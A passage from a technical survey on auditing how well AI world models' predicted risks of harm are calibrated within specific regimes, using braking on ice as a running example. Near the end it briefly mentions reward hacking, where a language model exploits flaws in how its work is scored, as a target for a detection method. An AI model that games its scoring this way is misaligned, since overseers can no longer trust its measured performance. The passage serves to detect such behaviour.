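A near miss is an outcome, so an auditor cannot use "cases that were nearly accidents" as a regime for predictions made beforehand. The auditor can instead treat a near miss as a separate event with its own predicted probability and check that probability over all cases. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so this check is more precise. Suppose a log of a million braking manoeuvres contains 1,000 near misses, two of which end in a collision. The log gives the rate of near misses to within about 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the chance that a near miss becomes a collision runs from about 0.02 to 0.7 per cent. The rate of near misses corresponds to occurrence and the chance of a collision to severity, which calibration on near misses does not test.

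Whether an event can define a regime also depends on when the prediction is made. If two cars come within a metre of each other at noon, that is an outcome for a prediction made a few seconds earlier. But it is part of the state for a prediction made just afterwards about whether they will collide in the next second, so "less than a metre apart and closing" is a valid regime for the later prediction.

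Sometimes a variable looks like a feature but depends on the outcome because of how people record it. Suppose investigators check for ice after every violation but after only a tenth of other stops. Of the 1,000 icy stops, they then record ice at all 208 that ended in a violation and at about 79 of the 792 that didn't. The apparent rate of violations on ice is 72 per cent, so a model that correctly predicts 0.208 seems to understate the risk by a factor of more than three. The auditor needs a record of the surface made before the outcome, or at least made in the same way whatever the outcome.

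Incident reports have a similar weakness, since they usually cover only the cases that went wrong. A count of 208 violations on ice can't be converted to a rate without the number of icy stops. Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between regimes. If drivers report half of the violations on ice but only a tenth of those on dry road, ice will appear 130 times as dangerous as dry road, when the true ratio is 26.

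Accident investigations are still one of the best ways to find regimes that nobody had thought of. Suppose investigators notice many violations on bridges when the air was just above freezing. They can define a regime as "on a bridge, with the air between 0 and 3 °C", because a car can determine both facts before it brakes, but not as "bridges where a violation happened", which depends on the outcome. Because the investigators chose this regime in response to those accidents, the same accidents cannot show whether the model understates the regime's risk.

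New data can show whether the model underestimates the risk on such bridges. If the model predicts a risk of 0.01 for each of the next 400 stops there, the expected number of violations is four. If 20 occur, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 8 per cent, and the developer has found a real error. If four or five occur, the earlier pattern on bridges may have been a coincidence, although 400 stops cannot rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

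## How to choose which regimes to audit

Investigators found the bridge regime only because accidents had happened there. A multicalibrated model can still be wrong on any regime outside the chosen family. For example, it could be calibrated on ice and at night but understate the risk fivefold on bridges when the air is just above freezing. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a more powerful family gives a stronger guarantee, because the guarantee covers every group that the family can identify. A developer who reports a small error over 40 regimes is therefore also claiming that no other regime is dangerous enough to need an audit, and this safety claim needs its own argument.

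### Hazard analysis and the operating domain

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for engineers working on real projects. A team first names the losses it wants to prevent and draws the boundary of the system. It then maps the control loops, lists the commands that would be unsafe in some context, and works out how each could come about.

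*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft that crashes because its computer disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air. The legs vibrate as they deploy, which produces a touchdown signal, and the computer wrongly registers a landing. To turn this scenario into a regime, a developer keeps the circumstances and leaves out the crash, since an outcome cannot define a regime. The regime might be "legs deploying, touchdown signal on, radar altitude above ten metres", which the computer can check before it acts.

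STPA can only produce scenarios that the team thinks of, and it doesn't show how common they are. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let teams check their list of scenarios for gaps.

Carmakers have a standard for a closely related problem, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers hazards caused by a system's insufficient specification or performance. BSI's *Driving safety forward* describes this as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. The braking model is an example, because no part of the car is broken when the model understates the risk on ice. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes as specific conditions of a driving scenario. One such condition might be a low sun that blinds the camera, which gives the regime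 "sun ahead of the car and less than ten degrees above the horizon". This search starts from known weaknesses of sensors and planning algorithms, so it can miss conditions that trigger an unknown one.

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. A developer can turn it into regimes mechanically. Ten attributes with four values each yield 40 regimes with one condition, 720 with two, and about a million that specify all ten. This method covers the intended environment evenly, including parts where nobody expects trouble. But it misses whatever the description leaves out, such as worn tyres, and its categories may be too coarse, as when a "rain" regime averages over drizzle and cloudbursts.

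### The specification and the verifier's bound

The safety specification defines an unsafe set of states, and a developer can work backwards from it to find the states from which the system could reach it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 30 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 200 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. If a stationary obstacle is 100 metres ahead, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the ice. States like the icy one form a natural regime to audit because errors in the predicted risk matter most there.

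The calculation fails if it relies on the model under audit. A model that leaves out ice would put icy cases at a distance of 100 metres outside the dangerous region, and the audit would skip them. The developer should therefore use the lowest friction that could plausibly occur. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that the world model itself should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

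A developer can also use a verifier's bound to choose regimes. If the verifier adds up the probabilities of many paths to harm, the developer can sort the paths by probability and audit the regimes that the most probable ones pass through. However, this method misses paths whose probability the model badly understates. Under the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere, only 1 per cent of violations come from ice, so ice would be near the bottom of the list.

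A better method is to raise the predicted risk in each regime to the highest value consistent with the data, then recompute the total predicted harm. For ice, this means raising the prediction from 0.01 to about 0.23, which increases the total by 22 per cent even though only 1 per cent of cases are on ice.

### Decision calibration

Some prediction errors never change what the planner does. If the planner accepts any action with a predicted risk below 0.05, predicting 0.01 instead of 0.02 changes nothing, but predicting 0.04 instead of 0.06 makes it accept an action it should have rejected. Auditors can therefore also choose sets of predictions just above or just below such a threshold.

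Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, build a definition on this idea. Let $\delta$ be a rule that picks an action from the prediction, and let $\ell(y,a)$ be the loss when the outcome is $y$ and the action is $a$. A model is decision calibrated for a class of losses if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(f(x)))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,\delta(f(x)))\bigr]$$

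for every loss in the class and every rule that is optimal for some loss in the class, where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the model's own prediction. Decision makers can then calculate their average loss in advance. Nor could they do better by switching to the optimal rule for another loss in the class.

For a harm event and a given rule, the condition reduces to one test for each action:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{\delta(f(x))=a\}\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

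Suppose a planner proceeds normally when the predicted risk is below 0.01, slows down when it is between 0.01 and 0.05, and refuses when it is higher. An auditor then has to check only three averages. Checking marginal calibration would require 100 averages for a model with 100 different predictions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their correction on a network that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions, which a hospital uses to decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the two almost matched. For 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible actions, the correction took about five steps and slightly improved accuracy. The benefit was smaller on a task with 1,000 image classes.

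The number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be intractable. It is tractable for a single harm event, because each action corresponds to a range of predicted probabilities.

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) considers a cautious decision maker who knows only that a model has passed certain tests, and who wants the best result in the worst world consistent with them. For a problem with $m$ actions, the paper proves that once the $m$ tests above hold exactly, the best policy is to act as if the predictions were correct, and that adding further tests doesn't change this. The theorem assumes finitely many actions and a decision maker who cares only about the average outcome.

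If the model is calibrated only within bins, the cautious policy treats every prediction in a bin as the bin's average. Suppose a bin runs from 0.02 to 0.08, with an average of 0.04. A planner with a limit of 0.05 would then accept an action with a predicted risk of 0.07. Putting a bin edge at 0.05 avoids this. Kiyani and colleagues also tried a cautious policy for models trained on squared error. On bicycle-hire data under normal conditions, it earned slightly less than a policy that took the predictions at face value (0.463 against 0.474). In the world that was worst for the face-value policy, the cautious policy earned more (0.412 against 0.393).

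A developer may not know the planner's threshold in advance. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines cutoff calibration error as the largest mass-weighted error over all intervals of predictions. If it is at most $\delta$, the average error on an interval $I$ is at most $\delta/\Pr[f(x)\in I]$. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.001 and 2 per cent of predictions lie just below the threshold, their average error can still be 0.05, so a predicted risk of 0.05 could be an actual risk of 0.10. The paper also proves that, for a choice between two actions, the expected loss from trusting the predictions is at most $2\delta$ higher than that of the best policy that never becomes less cautious as the prediction rises.

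*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, by Gopalan and colleagues, shows why the restriction to such monotone policies matters. A finite sample can measure how much a planner would gain from the best monotone adjustment of the predictions, but no finite sample can measure the gain if every gradually changing adjustment is allowed. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) seeks calibration measures that protect any decision maker and that an auditor can estimate efficiently.

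Risk-averse planners need a further extension, because their losses rise faster than the damage does. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that checking a planner with sharp thresholds takes at least about $\sqrt{m}$ cases, where $m$ is now the number of features of the outcome needed to express the losses. If the planner shifts its choice gradually as the predicted losses change, the number of cases no longer depends on $m$. The difficulty doesn't arise when harm is a yes-or-no event, because every loss is then a linear function of $Y$.

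Decision calibration still doesn't detect the error on ice. With the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere, the planner accepts every action, and 1 per cent of those actions end in a violation, as predicted. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee concerns averages, not individual decisions, and that decision rules which use $x$ directly require multicalibration. A developer can combine decision calibration with multicalibration by testing each action within each regime, for instance "accepted on ice". With 40 regimes and three actions, this takes 120 tests, compared with 4,000 for checking 100 predicted values in each regime.

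Another difficulty is that Zhao and colleagues assume the action affects the loss but not the outcome, as when taking an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. A car's action does affect the outcome, and the log contains outcomes only for the actions the car took. If the planner refuses every action with a predicted risk above 0.05, nobody learns whether those predictions were right. The accepted actions are easier to check, and they are also the ones for which understating the risk can cause harm.

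### Regimes learned from data

A developer can also use an algorithm to find candidate regimes. One simple method is to compute the residual $Y-f(x)$ for each case in one part of the log and fit a shallow decision tree to the residuals. Each leaf is a regime with a short description, such as "ice and faster than 60 km/h", and the developer tests the suspicious leaves on the rest of the log. In the log of 100,000 braking cases, a tree would easily separate the cases on ice from the others.

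Trees miss regimes that are smaller than their minimum leaf size. With a minimum of 50 cases, a tree could not isolate the ten icy cases in a log of 1,000. A tree that chooses one split at a time can also miss errors that appear only when two features combine. Suppose two independent conditions each hold half the time. If the predicted risk is 0.1 too low when exactly one of them holds and 0.1 too high otherwise, the errors average to zero on both sides of a split on either condition alone.

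Trees need named features, which images and other raw sensor data lack. Slice discovery methods find coherent groups of cases on which a model performs badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that early methods relied on recorded labels, while later ones such as Domino look for clusters in a neural network's internal representation of the data. According to *CASPER* (2026), Domino then describes each cluster by matching it against a list of candidate phrases. A developer with many dashcam images could discover the group "wet leaves on the road" this way without planning to look for it.

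These methods need some changes before they suit a calibration audit. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some margin. Ice would be an error slice even for a model that predicts the true rates, because outcomes there are harder to predict. The model's squared error would be 0.165 on ice, compared with 0.0095 overall. The auditor should therefore search for groups with a large average residual instead. *CASPER* describes a method that clusters positive and negative cases separately. An auditor would have to redefine these clusters by features known before the outcome.

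Any regime chosen for its bad results, including one found by a search, needs to be confirmed on new data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists groups that one search tool found in tests of language models. A group defined by two properties had an error rate of 88 per cent, and adding a third property raised this to 95 per cent. The paper treats these groups as candidates and warns that a long combination of properties is not evidence that each one explains the errors.

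Even a confirmed slice may have the wrong boundaries. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores methods on data with known slices, partly by taking the ten cases a method assigns most confidently to a slice and counting how many belong to the known slice. A method can get all ten right and still miss most of the regime. For a safety claim, the developer needs to know how much of the dangerous regime the slice covers.

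Sometimes the data suggest groups, but we can't tell for certain which group each case belongs to. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, assume that the cases come from several overlapping distributions and treat each distribution as a group. If wheel slip and temperature suggest a 70 per cent chance that a case belongs to the "winter driving" group, 70 per cent of its error can count towards that group. Their method calibrates on all plausible clusterings at once. Over $T$ successive predictions, its total calibration error grows like $T^{1/2}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for finding the clusters first and then calibrating on them. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000 for a million predictions. The method also works when the clusters are too close together to separate reliably. However, clusters reflect what is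 common and similar, so a dangerous condition that barely changes the sensor readings will not form one.

### Adversarial search in simulation

Logs contain few accidents, but a developer can search for them in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users, to make the system fail. The agent looks for the most likely path to failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

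$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_t\in E,$$

where the $a_i$ are the disturbances, the $s_i$ are the resulting states and $E$ is the set of failures. The agent earns more for likelier disturbances. In the version in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure costs the agent a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one, which steers the search towards near misses and then failures. Researchers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance and autonomous driving.

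A failure path ends in the outcome, so the developer needs to define a regime from an earlier point on it. Suppose the search finds a collision in which the car ahead brakes on a downhill bend just as the camera loses sight of it. The developer can go back two seconds and use the information the car had then, which gives the regime "downhill bend, vehicle less than 30 metres ahead". The developer can then compare the predicted risk in that regime with real outcomes.

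The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. For example, one path to failure might have a probability of one in a million, while another kind of accident has 10,000 variants with a probability of one in 100 million each. The search returns the single path, although the variants together are 100 times as likely. Running the search many times from different starting states reduces this problem. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) combines the method with states that experts consider critical.

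A more serious limitation is that the search cannot find a failure that the simulator does not produce. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the simulator contains the models of the other agents and of the environment's dynamics. If the simulator is the world model under audit, the search finds harm that the model already predicts, while the audit needs harm that the model underestimates. The developer should therefore search an independent simulator for failures to which the world model gives a low probability. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that simulated evaluation is informative only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system and covers the relevant operating conditions.

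### A ranking rule

These sources can easily produce more regimes than a developer can test. A simple rule ranks them by how much each could contribute to the error in predicted harm:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{visit frequency}\times\text{plausible within-regime error}\times\text{severity}.$$

Visit frequency is the regime mass when the planner under audit chooses the actions. Plausible error is how far the true risk could exceed the predicted risk, given the data so far. Severity is the average damage when the harm event occurs. If severity is constant within the regime, the product of the three is the most that the model could plausibly underpredict harm there.

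Suppose the model that predicts 0.01 everywhere is checked against a log of 100,000 braking cases. A pedestrian stepped into the road in 20 of them, and none of those 20 ended in a violation. Let a violation have severity 100 if it involves a pedestrian and 1 otherwise. In the table, the plausible error is the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate minus the prediction.

| Regime | Visits per 100,000 | Violations | Plausible error | Severity | Contribution per 100,000 |
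|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20,000 | 310 | 0.007 | 1 | 140 |
| Ice | 1,000 | 208 | 0.22 | 1 | 220 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 20 | 0 | 0.13 | 100 | 260 |

The pedestrian regime comes first even though no violation has occurred there, because 20 cases are too few to rule out a high risk. About 300 harmless test runs would lower the upper bound to 0.01 and the contribution to zero. Ice would stay on the list even with more data, because the model is wrong there and needs correcting.

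The contributions of overlapping regimes cannot be added. The excess violations at night come entirely from icy nights, and on dry nights the model slightly overstates the risk. Once the developer corrects the predictions on ice, night should rank lower on the audit list.

The ranking also changes with the planner. A route planner that predicts ice will be as safe as dry road might start to use icy short cuts. If this raised the number of icy cases from 1,000 to 5,000, ice's contribution would rise to 1,100. Wang and colleagues note that the planner's search determines which parts of a model matter most, so a developer should recompute visit frequencies after every major change to the planner.

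The rule depends on rough judgments, especially about severity, and it can miss errors that cancel within a regime, so a low score is weak evidence that a regime is safe. The rule is best used to decide what to test first.

### Large families and expert lists

Auditing a richer family of regimes misses less, but it needs more data, and the Bonferroni correction weakens each statement. The developer can limit this weakening by dividing the allowed probability of a false alarm unequally among the regimes. Suppose ice is one of 40 named regimes and has 1,000 cases. If half of the allowed probability goes to the named regimes and half to a million learned ones, the margin of error on the violation rate on ice is about 0.04. If it is divided equally among all the regimes, the margin is about 0.07.

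Experts can define named regimes without looking at the outcomes, so a modest number of cases is enough to test them. Named regimes can also include conditions that have never occurred in the log, and people can act on them, for example by forbidding the car to drive on ice. By contrast, a cluster in a neural network's internal representation may have no clear meaning and may change when the developer retrains the network.

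But experts overlook things, and the features they choose may not be the ones that cause errors. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) argues that recorded attributes such as a patient's age or sex form coherent groups but may not reflect the main factors behind a model's errors. Dai and colleagues likewise object that predefined categories only approximate more complex phenomena.

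A safety claim should rest on named regimes, because an outsider can understand and check them. Learned regimes are better used to look for gaps in the list of named ones. If a search finds an error that new data confirm, the developer should describe the regime in terms of recorded features and add it to the list. If repeated searches with adequate data find no large errors, that supports the list's completeness, but only for regimes the searches could have found.

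### Unrecorded features and missing data

No search can isolate a regime that depends on a feature missing from the log. A related feature may reveal part of the problem. Suppose the car doesn't record ice but does record air temperature, and that 5,000 of the 100,000 cases occur below freezing, including 800 of the 1,000 icy ones. The violation rate below freezing is then

$$\frac{800\times0.208+4{,}200\times0.008}{5{,}000}=0.04.$$

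The measured rate is four times the prediction, so the audit detects an error, but the true rate on ice is still five times higher than the measured rate.

Inferring the missing group from other readings has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues assume that the outcome does not depend on the group once the features are known, and ice violates this assumption if it raises the risk in ways the recorded features don't capture. Measuring the feature directly in a random sample is better. If inspectors checked the surface for 2 per cent of stops, chosen before the outcome, they would find about 20 icy stops. About four of these would be violations, compared with the 0.2 that the model predicts.

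For a regime with no data, the plausible error is almost 1, so the ranking depends only on frequency and severity. The developer can collect data on a test track, exclude the regime from the operating domain, or replace the model's prediction with a deliberately high one. Excluding a regime works only if the system can recognise it in time and has a safe alternative, and neither is true of a car that enters black ice at speed.

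Auditors can partly measure the total probability of the regimes that nobody has thought of. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, takes the probability that the next case is of a new kind to be the share of logged cases whose kind appears only once in the log. If 50 of 100,000 cases had a combination of conditions that occurred only once, about one future case in 2,000 will have a combination absent from the log. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it covers only combinations of features that the log records. The contents list of ISO 21448 includes a clause on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on activities after release, which include watching for new problems.

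### Who should choose

If the developer alone chooses the regimes, it has an incentive to pick those where the model does well, or to draw their boundaries so that errors cancel. Fixing the list before anyone sees the test outcomes removes some of this freedom. An independent auditor can remove more by adding regimes that the developer did not know about during training. A model corrected on a published list may do well only on that list.

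Some of the choices are value judgments, such as how much worse an injured pedestrian is than a dented bumper, or how large an error is tolerable in a regime that affects few people. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society's risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. The same applies to the severities in the ranking rule, because they determine whose risks the auditor examines first. Engineers know best which sensors fail in low sun, but cyclists bear part of the risk and may know of dangerous situations that never appear in a car's log.

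## What tests on real models have found

Most tests of calibration within regimes use groups of people, such as married people over 60, or topics, such as medicine. The studies below measure how often a model that is calibrated on average is also calibrated within groups, and how much correction helps. None of them compares a vehicle's or robot's predicted risk of harm with real accidents.

### The 2024 comparison

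Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five datasets were tables, two contained text and two contained images. The outcomes in the tables included defaulting on a debt. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as people who are married and over 60, or online comments that mention Muslims. They compared uncorrected models with the same models after ordinary recalibration and after multicalibration.

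They report the calibration error in the worst group, using a smoothed version of the expected calibration error that needs no bins. They don't multiply it by the group's mass, so an error in a small group counts as much as one in a large group. The braking model that predicts 0.01 everywhere would have an error of zero overall and about 0.2 on ice.

The table gives results for MEPS, a medical survey of about 11,000 people. Isotonic regression is a standard recalibration method that ignores the groups and adjusts the predictions without changing their order. The last column shows results for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

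| Model | Uncorrected: overall | Uncorrected: worst group | Isotonic: overall | Isotonic: worst group | Multicalibrated: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.015 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The neural network and logistic regression were well calibrated from the start, and neither correction improved their worst group. Naive Bayes, a simple method that is often overconfident, improved a lot with both. Isotonic regression cut the decision tree's overall calibration error by two thirds, which made the tree better calibrated on average than the neural network, but its worst-group error was still about twice the network's.

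After multicalibration, the error is 0.104 for every model, and the overall errors and accuracies are also identical across models. This would happen if the best setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the original model, an option Hansen and colleagues tried. If so, the last column shows what the algorithm can learn by itself and gives little evidence of how well it repairs a trained model.

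The other tables gave similar results. On three of them, multicalibration improved the worst group of well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. On HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, it improved the worst group by 0.03 to 0.07, but holding back data for the correction lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2 per cent. Correcting on the training data avoids that loss, but it made many models on the credit-default data worse by 0.05 to 0.1.

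Larger models gained more, with the original algorithm lowering the worst group's error in five of six tests on text and images. For a vision model that examines tissue for cancer, that error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For DistilBERT, a small language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, although isotonic regression reduced it more, to 0.032. The largest language model had about 90 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

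These results are only weak evidence about rare regimes. Hansen and colleagues left out groups below 0.5 per cent of a dataset because the algorithms tend to overfit them. Ice, with a mass of 1 per cent, would be above that limit, but braking downhill on ice, with a mass of 0.1 per cent, would be below it. In MEPS, a group at the limit would contain about 55 people, so a frequency measured in it would have a margin of error of about 0.13. Part of the worst-group error in the table may therefore be due to chance.

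The outcomes were also common. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) lists rates between 12 and 75 per cent for the same five tables. An error of 0.02 matters little for an event that happens in a fifth of cases, but if the predicted risk of a harm is 0.01, the same error could mean that the true risk is 0.03, three times the prediction. A model that is "nearly multicalibrated" by this study's standard could therefore still have a large relative error on a rare harm.

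### Boosting and its use at Meta

MCGrad is a newer algorithm that doesn't need a list of groups. It fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. The trees can split cases by their features and by the model's current prediction, so a single leaf can isolate icy cases with predictions near 0.01. The algorithm then repeats the process, starting from the corrected predictions, until the error on held-out data stops falling.

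Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tables with up to 3.2 million cases, starting from a logistic regression. For each group, they found the largest gap between predictions and outcomes over any range of predictions, and divided it by the gap that chance would typically produce. Their score is the highest of these ratios. Over a large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the score by 56 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for isotonic regression and 1 per cent for the original algorithm. On a short list of named groups, MCGrad reduced it by 54 per cent, the original algorithm by 36 per cent, and a rival boosting method that was given the list by 51 per cent.

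Tax and colleagues say this contradicts the finding of Hansen and colleagues that isotonic regression often competes with multicalibration, but the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model predicts 0.30 for everyone in a group, and the true rate is 0.31. In a group of 10,000 people, the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, and in a group of a million it is about 22 times what chance would typically produce. Hansen and colleagues would report an error of 0.01 for both groups. Large datasets can therefore provide overwhelming evidence of small errors.

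MCGrad also adds a flexible model to a simple one. It improved the logistic regression's log loss, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, by about 10 per cent. Some of its advantage therefore probably comes from better overall prediction. But better prediction doesn't guarantee less bias within groups, as Ye and Li's simulation showed with random forests.

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) cite the results of Hansen and colleagues and ask whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They prove that a procedure like MCGrad's produces a multicalibrated model if its corrections can target any interval of predictions and the developer rounds the final predictions to a finite set of values. The guarantee covers the worst group, while an earlier analysis covered only the average over groups. The procedure doesn't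 necessarily need less data than older boosting methods.

One of MCGrad's default settings could be a problem for rare harms. To prevent overfitting, the algorithm adds up $f(x)(1-f(x))$ over the cases in each leaf and rejects any split that leaves a leaf with a total below 20. For small predictions, this total is roughly the number of harms the model predicts. In the log of 100,000 braking cases, the model predicts about ten violations on ice, so the algorithm would reject a split that isolates ice, even though 208 violations occurred there. It could still isolate ice in steps, for example if a split on temperature first raised the predictions for cold days. Otherwise the developer would need about twice as many icy cases or a lower limit. The more the model understates a regime's risk, the harder this setting makes it to isolate that regime.

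Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Tax and colleagues report that MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24 of the 27 models they tested live. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it reduced the expected calibration error for 86 per cent of them, and the median reduction was 54 per cent. For a tenth of the models, the error rose by 8 per cent or more. Tax and colleagues investigated a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data, such as training and test cases from different populations.

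The company reported these production results itself, as averages over all cases rather than errors within groups. They show that the method works at scale and usually improves ordinary calibration. One live model illustrates how little an average score reveals about rare events. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, which suggests that the event it predicts is uncommon. MCGrad improved that score by less than half a per cent, but it produced a one-third improvement in a measure of how well the model picks out positive cases.

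### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimate the probability that an answer from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, is correct. They ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "True" as a score. They correct this score with a multicalibration algorithm, using two families of groups. The first groups questions by topic, which they find by clustering. The second groups answers by features of the reasoning that the model writes out beforehand, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or treats several answers as plausible.

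The tests used four sets of questions, with between 2,938 and 4,126 held-out answers in each. On PopQA, a set of short-answer questions, a correction that ignored groups reduced the predictor's mean squared error from 0.382 to 0.148. But in the worst topic, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.436, or a typical gap of 66 percentage points. Correcting by topic reduced the average squared gap to 0.090, or a typical gap of 30 points.

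Some of the remaining error may be noise. The smallest topics contain about 1 per cent of the answers, or 41 on PopQA. With ten confidence bins, chance alone could add as much as 0.06 to the squared gap, which is too little to explain 0.436. A predictor that had been corrected on average was therefore badly wrong in an identifiable regime, and including the topics in the correction removed most of the error.

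The errors can also cancel within a topic, as they do between ice and dry road. Fedorova and colleagues looked at answers about computer security to which the topic-corrected predictor gave 70 to 80 per cent confidence. Its confidence averaged 76 per cent and 75 per cent of the answers were correct, so it seemed well calibrated. But only 50 per cent were correct when the written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 91 per cent of the rest.

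These groups meet the requirement that a regime be defined before the outcome is known, because another language model assigns them by reading only the written reasoning, not the correct answer. The reasoning doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer, as long as its features correlate with the predictor's errors. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the mean squared error by a further 4.5 to 15 per cent. The reasoning groups alone reduced the worst-topic error on PopQA from 0.436 to 0.192.

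Fedorova and colleagues also applied the full correction learned on one question set to another, and it improved on the uncorrected scores in 11 of 12 transfers. The exception was the transfer from PopQA to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Qwen3-8B answers 21 per cent of the PopQA questions correctly, but 83 per cent of those in MMLU. The mean squared error on MMLU was 0.269 with the PopQA correction, 0.233 with no correction and 0.112 with a correction learned on MMLU itself.

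The method can predict any yes-or-no property of an answer. Fedorova and colleagues also applied it to unsafe responses, where adding the reasoning groups again reduced the squared error, and they propose using it for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These uses are closer to harm than the four main tests, which are about wrong answers. Wrong answers make up between 17 and 79 per cent of the total, so a developer who wants to predict an unsafe action that occurs once in 10,000 responses would need far more labelled examples.

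### Video models and known physical processes

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on processes whose true probabilities are known, such as a die, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pegs, so it does not have to estimate those probabilities from outcomes, as such tests usually do. It gives a model a starting image and a text prompt, generates 32 videos that differ only in their random numbers, and compares the outcomes with the known distribution. Another AI model reads the outcome from each video, and it agreed with human annotators in 94 per cent of a sample.

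Each scene is a single state $x$ whose true probabilities are known from physics and symmetry. CaliBench can therefore test calibration at individual states, which is impossible with data alone.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested six models on nine scenes. For four of the models, the table gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes.

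| Scene | SeeDance-2.0 | HappyHorse-1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Runway Gen-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at a fork (2 outcomes) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Person at a junction (2 outcomes) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Die (6 outcomes) | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lottery ball (20 outcomes) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die in all 32 videos, and HappyHorse-1.0 drew the same lottery ball in every readable one. Yet HappyHorse-1.0 split the balls at the fork exactly evenly, so good calibration in one scene did not imply good calibration in another. Small samples also produce some error by chance. With only 24 readable lottery videos, the number SeeDance-2.0 produced, even a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.35. After correcting for the number of tests, Sadeghi and colleagues found significant miscalibration in 28 of the 44 combinations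 of scene and model they could test.

A model of this kind could look right on average even if it always produced the same face for a given starting image. If that face varied between images, each face could still appear in a sixth of all videos. The average predicted probability of a six would then be correct, although the model would give one face a probability of 1 for every image.

With 32 videos, CaliBench can detect some errors on rare outcomes, but mostly overestimates. Underestimates, which are the dangerous errors for safety, are much harder to detect. The two leftmost bins of the peg board should together catch about 1 per cent of the balls. SeeDance-2.0 put far more than that into them on the animated board, and a handful of videos is enough to reveal such an overestimate. A European roulette wheel has one green pocket among 37, so a perfect model would produce no green result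 in 42 per cent of sets of 32 videos. It would take about 110 readable videos to show that a model produces green too rarely, and about 3,000 to show the same for an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000.

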